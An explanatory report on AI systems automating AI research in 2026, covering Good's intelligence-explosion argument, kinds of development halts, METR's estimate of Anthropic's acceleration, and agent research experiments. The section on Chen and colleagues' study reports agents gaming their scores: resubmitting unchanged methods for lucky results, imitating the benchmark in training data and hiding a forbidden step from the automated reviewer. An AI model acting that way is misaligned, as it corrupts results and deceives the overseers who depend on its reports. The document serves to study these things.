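# Whether a superintelligent AI could carry on its creator's research, and what halting AI development would do

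## How AI research is done and what a halt could stop

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then helps to build the AI after it. It is "full" when no human takes part. The idea dates from the 1960s, and people are interested in it mostly because it could lead to superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. In 2026 it became a practical matter for the companies that train frontier models, which are the most generally capable models of their time or close to it. Engineers at these companies now give much of their own work to the models. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The think tank IFP examined the letter's reasoning and found the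 term "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies.

Claims that AI "does AI research" are just as vague. Knowing what a laboratory does between one model and the next makes both easier to judge.

### From one model to the next

A laboratory can make a better model by using more computing power or by improving its software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines software as nearly everything except the chips: the design of the network, the training algorithm, the data, and the "scaffolding" of programs that lets a model use tools or work with other models. Software efficiency is the capability a unit of computing yields with current algorithms, data and training methods. The paper cites an estimate by Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012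 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months.

The cycle starts with a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Choosing the question takes the time of a few experienced people and very few chips. Researchers call the ability to tell which experiments are worth trying "research taste". It matters because ideas are plentiful. *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic's account of the part its Claude models play in its research, reports many more new ideas and initiatives than the staff can pursue.

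The next step is writing code for the experiment and for the infrastructure that runs it. This once took mainly engineers' time, but now it takes AI labour, meaning chips running existing models, plus engineers' time to direct the models and review their code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and human review had become a bottleneck there.

Researchers then run small experiments, often earlier ones with a few settings changed. Jack Clark writes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that many of the tasks, such as cleaning data or launching a run, would take a person a few hours. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is close to the work and has a stake in it. Small experiments need chips, but far fewer than a frontier model does. In an Anthropic project in April 2026, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) worked for a combined 800 hours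 on an AI safety problem and used about $18,000 worth of computing.

Somebody must then judge the results, which takes attention more than chips. Mistakes here are serious, because an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one. For example, the method the agents found in the April project did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models.

If enough changes look sound, the laboratory commits to a large training run. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns from a broad body of data. Later stages shape its behaviour and skills. Training a new generation can take months and draws heavily on research computing, meaning the chips a laboratory uses to run experiments, run AI systems that do research and train new models, rather than to serve customers. People and AI systems keep the runs going. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that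 began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested settings one by one and traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours. An engineer would normally have needed two to three days.

Staff and sometimes outside evaluators test the finished model for capabilities and dangers, which takes people, chips and calendar time. The company then decides separately whether to sell the model and whether to let its own researchers use it. Once the researchers have it, they use it to write code and run experiments for its successor, and the cycle starts again with a more capable model.

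### Helping, finishing a project, directing the programme

The weakest claim about AI in this cycle is that it helps human researchers. A person sets the goal, the model does part of the work, and the person checks it. Anthropic's code figures support only this claim.

A stronger claim is that AI does whole projects alone. A person gives the system a problem, and it forms hypotheses, designs and runs the experiments, and reports what it found. Anthropic's April project came close. The agents designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and many research questions have no clear score.

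The boldest claim is that AI directs the programme by picking the problems, dividing the chips among them and deciding when a large training run is worth its cost. Full recursive self-improvement requires this. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might in the near future. Clark gave a 60% or greater chance that AI research would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

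Evidence that AI can automate engineering does not show that it can automate research, and people disagree about how much that matters. Clark thinks AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but leaves open how much of the research it can take over. He thinks the field advances mostly by scaling up a system that works, fixing what breaks and scaling again, and that ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. If he is right, a system with little originality could still advance the field, though more slowly than one with original ideas. Others object that choosing the problem matters most, and that a system that works tirelessly but lacks judgement is still an assistant. Anthropic concedes that nobody knows whether present methods can produce such judgement, but argues that progress would speed up anyway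 because each researcher would direct far more work.

AI R&D automation is the share of AI development work that AI systems do. The speed-up factor is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period, or than they would without AI help. AI could do a large share of the work without speeding up progress much, since chips, training time and human review may still limit the pace. The speed-up factor also depends on the baseline. According to Global News, the evaluation organisation METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. IFP notes that Epoch's benchmarking showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. Both findings can be true if each new advance takes more research than the last and AI help only keeps progress at its earlier rate.

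### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic case that the cycle could run away comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. Suppose people build a machine that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
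4. The improved machine can do the same, and so can each one after it, until human intelligence is far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The weak point lies between steps 3 and 4. A machine that can design something better than itself might make only a small improvement, and the next improvement might be smaller still. Chalmers (2010) states the missing premise in *The Singularity*. If δ is the gap in intelligence between the first machine more intelligent than any human and its creator, the argument needs every machine in the series to build a successor that is better by at least δ. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

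Whether the loop leads to superintelligence depends on this premise. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the series passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. That series never ends either, but it levels off about 21% above where it began, well short of superintelligence.

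The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers points out that it only needs to hold for one kind of system, over enough steps to reach superintelligence. The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It could rely on programming ability instead, provided that better programmers can build still better programmers and that other abilities improve along with it.

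Good's steps also contain no timetable. Some early writers based one on computer hardware. In a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the designers experience time. Once the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months, so the infinite series fits into four years. Yudkowsky later dropped that argument, and new chips need factories in any case. Forethought therefore asks whether better software could sustain an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Its answer depends on whether the feedback loop outweighs diminishing returns. Growth models express the balance between the two as a single number, r.

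Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine soon. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, which quotations often leave out but Gizmodo includes. Chalmers's conclusion holds only if there are no "defeaters", events that keep intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention, the last of which would include a halt to AI research.

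### What stops, and who stops it

A halt means that a specified party stops a specified part of AI development for a specified time. The main kinds of halt interrupt the research cycle at different points.

| What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|
| Public release of a new model | Training, testing and all internal use, so the whole research cycle |
| Internal use of a new model | Training of other models, and research with older ones |
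| Use of a new model in AI research | Sale of the model, its use in other work, and research with older models |
| Pretraining | Small experiments, later training stages, software research, purchase of chips |
| All training | Coding, analysis and tests on existing models, but few new experiments, since most of them train something |
| All research | Service to customers with existing models |

Halting public release does the least to slow research. It may also widen the gap between what a company has and what everyone else has, which IFP counts among the risks of automated research. Halting pretraining removes the largest step but lets the search for better software continue. It can also create a compute overhang, in which computing power accumulates during the halt and could allow a sudden jump when the halt ends.

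Stopping the use of a new model in research is the narrowest way to interrupt recursive self-improvement. This is usually done with a waiting period, a fixed time after training when the developer may not use the model to improve later ones. Amodei included one in his principles for legislation, published on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the period would initially last 60 to 90 days, apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, and exempt safety work. Regulators could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

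A pause that only delays the use of a new model can set research back much less than a pause of the same length that stops all research. Suppose two laboratories each finish a new model that would make research 10% faster than the old one does, and both announce a 14-day pause. The first laboratory adopts a waiting period, during which its researchers keep working with the old model. In 14 days they do what would have taken about 12.7 days with the new model, so they lose a little over one day of progress. The second laboratory stops all research and loses the full 14 days. If the new model would instead double the speed of research, the first laboratory would lose seven days. The setback from a waiting period therefore grows as AI does more of the work, while a full stop sets research back 14 days in either case.

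A company can combine these measures. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had postponed pretraining, held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, paused general releases and adopted a 14-day waiting period, according to Global News. A halt also frees people and chips for other work. IFP would define pacing as moving both from the riskiest automated research to safety work or wider use of existing models.

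The effect of a halt also depends on who takes part. A single company can stop at once, but Anthropic thinks this mostly changes which company leads. A government can stop every laboratory in its own country but not those abroad. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Amodei considers a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes developers can build it safely.

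If everyone agreed to halt AI development and complied, no one could take the lead by continuing. Anthropic considers compliance hard to verify, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and its inputs have many ordinary uses. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the halt, what ends it and who decides.

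## How much AI sped up research at Anthropic in 2026

A laboratory loses more during a waiting period when AI does more to speed up its research. For most of 2026, outsiders could hardly estimate that speedup, because they had little to go on except what the laboratories chose to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave an outside estimate for one laboratory. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models and credit to run them.

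### Eleven weeks inside the company

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it. According to a list quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, historical data on the efficiency of its algorithms, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents. The team also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it judged too sensitive.

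The scores for unreleased models were probably the most valuable information that outsiders lacked, because a trend drawn from public releases leaves out the systems that a laboratory's own researchers are already using. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

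METR compared Anthropic before and after October 2025, since no one could run a controlled experiment with an identical Anthropic that didn't use AI. This comparison can show that the pace of research changed, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because the effect of AI is mixed with the effects of anything else that changed after October 2025.

### How an index turns many test scores into one number

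A single benchmark is a poor measure of pace. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%, so the score climbs quickly in the middle and barely moves at either end. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. AECI is Anthropic's version of that index.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model receives one capability number, C. Each benchmark receives a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

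score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A program then searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140, a hard one has 155, and both have a steepness of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score about 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A later model at 155 should score 95% and 50%. The same five-point gain on the index therefore adds 7 percentage points on one benchmark and 23 on the other. The index can also be used to rate a model that was tested on only some of the benchmarks.

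The analyst plots each model's single capability score against date, fits one straight line before October 2025 and another after it, and divides the second slope by the first. Epoch AI uses similar methods to look for acceleration in its own index. In one, it chooses between a single straight line and a line with one bend, using a statistical criterion that penalises the extra complexity. Epoch also fits several curves that steepen gradually, since progress need not change speed on a particular date.

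The units of the index are arbitrary, but this does not affect the ratio of two slopes. A harder problem is that the method does not guarantee that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. The forum user dprkay (2026) suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that such indices may tend towards straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do.

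### The result and how far it moves

METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay estimated from the published graph that the newer slope is about 29 points a year, which would put the earlier one near 15. At the newer rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, so 14 days without any research would lose progress that used to take almost 27 days.

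The confidence interval accounts for scatter around the fitted lines but not for the choice of method. Other reasonable methods gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the factor falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. One possible reason is that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make any normal pace afterwards look fast. METR lists this among the ways its estimate could be too high.

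METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or to 3. Those two numbers are METR's opinion, based partly on evidence it could not publish, though some accounts present them as a confidence interval.

The factor of 1.9 could reflect a faster pace, one large jump, or both, and only a faster pace would keep adding to Anthropic's lead. In spring 2026 the company introduced Mythos, a model family above its Opus models, and the first Mythos model scored far above the earlier trend. dprkay had an AI model redraw the graph with a jump at Mythos, and the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 if the new slope begins ten weeks later. This rough check, made without the underlying data,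 suggests that a jump explains part of the 1.9 but not all of it. dprkay guesses that the factor was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached about 2 only recently.

The unreleased models also help explain why Epoch's benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August, as IFP noted. From the public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That is hard to argue when the newer internal models are included.

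AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers a program or grader can check, and success on these may not carry over to broader, vaguer work. Developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmarks. But METR noted that AECI has at times understated the growth of models' real-world effects. The full title of METR's November report on publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

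### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR first considered the most obvious rival explanation, computing power. Anthropic trains each generation of models with more compute than the last, but it already did so before October 2025. Compute could explain the change only if it had started to grow faster, and the team was confident that this was not the cause.

The remaining possible causes are AI help, hiring, and other changes inside the company. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. EconoTimes reports that the team had no decisive evidence on this point and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. By dprkay's count, the assessment quotes 11 researchers, two of whom mentioned hiring, and one of those two considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a cause unrelated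 to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

A ban on using AI for research would remove only part of the 1.9-fold speed-up, because the gains from hiring or better organisation would remain. If the earlier rate is 1, the new rate is 1.9 and the acceleration is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that, it contributes 0.72 and everything else contributes 0.18. Without AI, the laboratory would still run at 1.18 times its old rate, so a ban would slow its research by a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18). The true figure could be higher, because this calculation leaves out any help that AI already gave before October 2025.

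Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. How well AI handles whole projects is a separate question, as is whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups.

### Why twelvefold researchers do not make a twelvefold laboratory

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls on Slack, estimates of how much AI multiplied people's productivity reached a factor of 12 in October. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. A laboratory can have many employees with gains this large and still only double its pace of research.

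Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days, five for writing code and five for reading, thinking and discussing results. If AI makes only the coding 12 times as fast, the coding takes about 0.4 days and the whole project takes 5.4. The researcher can truthfully report a twelvefold gain at coding but finishes projects only 1.85 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take five days, so the pace could at most double.

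The laboratory as a whole speeds up even less, because it also needs chips for experiments. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the overall speed-up of research equals the speed-up of labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, the 1.85-fold speed-up of labour in the example makes research 1.4 times as fast. By the same rule, a laboratory needs researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double its pace. If everyone really were 12 times as productive at everything, the laboratory would move about 3.9 times as fast.

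The ten-day example is too strict in one respect. It assumes that every project needs the same mixture of code and other work, whereas researchers can switch to projects that use more code once code is cheap. Kwa allows for this with a standard formula from economics:

Y = q_c^β × q_o^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, q_c is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If other work stays constant and code output grows by a factor of M, research output per person grows by a factor of M^β. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If β is one half, research output per person grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Under Greenblatt's rule, this corresponds to a speed-up of 1.77 times for the whole laboratory.

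If every project needed a fixed mix of coding and other work, and the other work took half the time, code output could at most double. The eightfold rise therefore suggests either that researchers changed what they do or that much of the new code adds little. Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote more lines of code per finished task, with a central estimate of 1.83 times as many. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the estimated gain per researcher to a factor of about 2. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, though others at METR disagree. Anthropic also calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

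People are also poor judges of their own speed. The developers in the 2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Better tools and more practice have surely changed the result since, but people may still overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. These estimates differ partly because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

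How the company asks the question also matters. In the spring, Anthropic reported that staff felt about four times as productive. Redwood Research then asked the company, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, to publish the question's wording and say how long people had spent answering. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because staff had answered them with little thought.

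### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published several numbers about AI in its research. They measure different things, so they can differ without being inconsistent.

| Figure | When | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | May 2026 | Share of merged code that Claude wrote |
| 26% | August 2026 | Share of AI R&D that Claude "leads" |
| At least 1.5 times | September 2026 | Pace of progress, in the Opus 5.5 system card |
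| About 1.7 times | By early November 2026 | Pace of progress, in the Haiku 5.5 system card |
| 1.9 times | October 2026 | Growth of AECI scores since October 2025, as METR estimated it |

The first two rows describe AI R&D automation. The 80% covers only coding and counts every line of code equally, whether it belongs to a training algorithm or a throwaway chart. The 26% comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company described in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index counts work that Claude leads under human supervision, and was below 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

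If Claude led 26% of the work without taking up any human time, and people did the other 74% as before, the staff would finish the whole programme 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the work that people lead raises this factor, but the factor is lower if Claude mostly leads less important tasks. METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact tasks in model training on their own.

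The last three rows concern pace, and they differ mainly because their data end at different times. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Opus 5.5 figure, reported by thezvi, is a lower bound, so a later estimate of 1.9 does not contradict it. With only a year of data after the dividing line, a few strong models at the end can make the slope much steeper.

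System cards also assess one model at a time. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described the model's ability to accelerate research as "in line with current trends", but a model can fit a trend that is much steeper than it was a year earlier.

### The redactions

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions, to disclose that the report had been redacted, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Its researchers and Anthropic's were also unsure how to fit the evidence together, so even the full report might not have settled the matter.

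Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could speed up other AI developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a longer defence by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it and worsen the risks that worry METR. He also acknowledged a commercial motive. Both reasons are plausible, and an outsider cannot tell how much each mattered. The redactions weaken the 1.9 figure least, because METR published the graph behind it, and the 80% figure more, because readers cannot examine the alternative causes METR considered.

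### Whether Anthropic crossed its early-warning threshold

The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. The policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, for the reasons shown in the worked example.

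In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put AI's speedup of its research below a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

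METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then. METR's earlier review of the February risk report, published in May (METR, 2026), also accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to support it.

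Anthropic's position then changed within days. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November the company amended its share sale prospectus to say it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner argues that both documents can be right, since the system card assesses a single model and the prospectus assesses the direction of the company's research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi instead argues that Anthropic could not confidently conclude that a close relative of Model 3 was below the threshold only days after METR had published its estimate of 1.9.

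It is reasonable to use forecasts, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind them is finished, and a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it has failed in the past to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But forecasts are the hardest evidence for outsiders to check, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that the redactions kept it from sharing. Anthropic does not specify in the prospectus which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that the company would within weeks publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against the policy.

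## AI agents given whole research projects

METR's estimate for Anthropic mostly reflects AI helping human researchers. In several 2026 experiments, AI agents took on the harder task of working on a research problem for hours or days with little or no human steering. How well they did depended heavily on whether a program could score every attempt. With a score, an agent can make a change, keep it if the score improves, and try again, which researchers call hill-climbing. Many research questions have no such score, so somebody has to judge whether the answer is good.

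### Problems with a score

Anthropic gives its new models a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors and asks them to make the program run as fast as possible. Clark reports average speed-ups over the original program of 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 in November, 30 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 times for Mythos Preview in April. A human researcher would need an estimated four to eight hours to make the program four times faster.

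These figures don't show how far a person would get with more time, so they don't establish that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as a person. The task also suits agents unusually well, because it is easy to measure whether the program runs faster and each trial takes few resources. A laboratory's own training code probably has less waste left to remove, because skilled engineers have already worked on it for years.

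Agents did less well on PostTrainBench, which tests how well they can improve small open models through further training. In April 2026 the best agents, running Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 25% to 28%. The finished versions released by the small models' developers, which serve as the human baseline, scored 51%. Newer models may have closed some of that gap.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August with Anthropic's involvement, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a problem closer to a laboratory's daily research. The agents had to invent training methods to reduce ten "alignment failures" in a model, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying a harmful request hidden in a trick prompt. Public benchmarks already existed for many such failures, so a program could score every attempt.

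For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the other agents to build on.

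A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Raising a model from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, its ordinary average is 57% but its geometric mean is only 40%. If it makes no improvement on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents.

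On that hidden benchmark, the agents' top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, although these were much smaller than frontier models. In an early trial closer to real production, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The resulting model came close to the released model's alignment scores, but only on the ten failures the study measured.

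To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

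Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. The agents could learn from every trial, and their reported score was the best of roughly 150. Picking the highest score also rewards luck. If 150 equally good methods each received a score with some random error, the top score would exceed the true value by about 2.6 standard deviations of that error on average. The researchers see a case for having people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

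They also tested whether agents benefit from starting with a human idea. Thirty runs began from one of the human ideas, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas brought no improvement. This is only limited evidence against human guidance, because both groups had read the same human-written literature and the guided agents could abandon their starting idea.

Agents can also raise a score without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

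### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, first published in July, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that no program could grade. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then review the agent's answer as they would a submission to a leading conference. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is much noisier. When the AI conference NeurIPS ran its selection twice with different committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

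The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first was whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits and control it by altering the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to sound when new data made the predictions worse and stay silent when the data had changed harmlessly.

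Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, full access to the web, chips for experiments and $3,000 for model usage. People intervened to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

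The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the personality study, the agent had picked five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", without a principled reason. It trained a model on text typical of each trait, and its main measure was how many words typical of that trait the model then used. David Africa, one of the original authors, called this potentially circular, because the word count could rise without showing real control over the model's personality. The agent also conceded in its paper that altering weights worked no better than an existing method.

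In the alarm study, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". He also found that the agent's alternative alarm largely repeated published methods.

Both agents started with reasonable hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early approaches, but rejected the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never resumed searching, although it had more than 100 hours left. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

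To check whether the model or its software tools had caused the failure, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for running agents. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the earlier one had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. It also spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its chosen solution properly. The team again found no new contribution, so a second model failed in much the same way, though on only one question.

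Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already settled on their own approaches. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The task required a paper, so an agent could not simply report that it had failed to find an answer. No human researcher tried the questions under the same six-day limit, and the original authors had taken far longer. Opus 4.8 was not the strongest model available, but the team could not test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

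Chen and colleagues' study is still a useful comparison because both studies used Opus 4.8. The model found useful methods when it had a score to improve, but its papers were rejected when it had none. The score probably explains much of the difference, although writing a paper worthy of a top conference is also harder than beating 30 untested ideas.

### OpenAI's research intern

Laboratories also have evidence from their own staff's daily use of agents. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set a deadline for the intern and a deadline of March 2028 for a more capable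 automated AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI reports strong progress towards the 2028 target and intends that system to work under human supervision too.

The definition doesn't specify how often an intern must succeed or how much direction it may need, and OpenAI gives no threshold for meeting it. The company published several measures of how its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. eWeek points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Time an agent spends on a bad idea counts as much as time it spends solving a problem.

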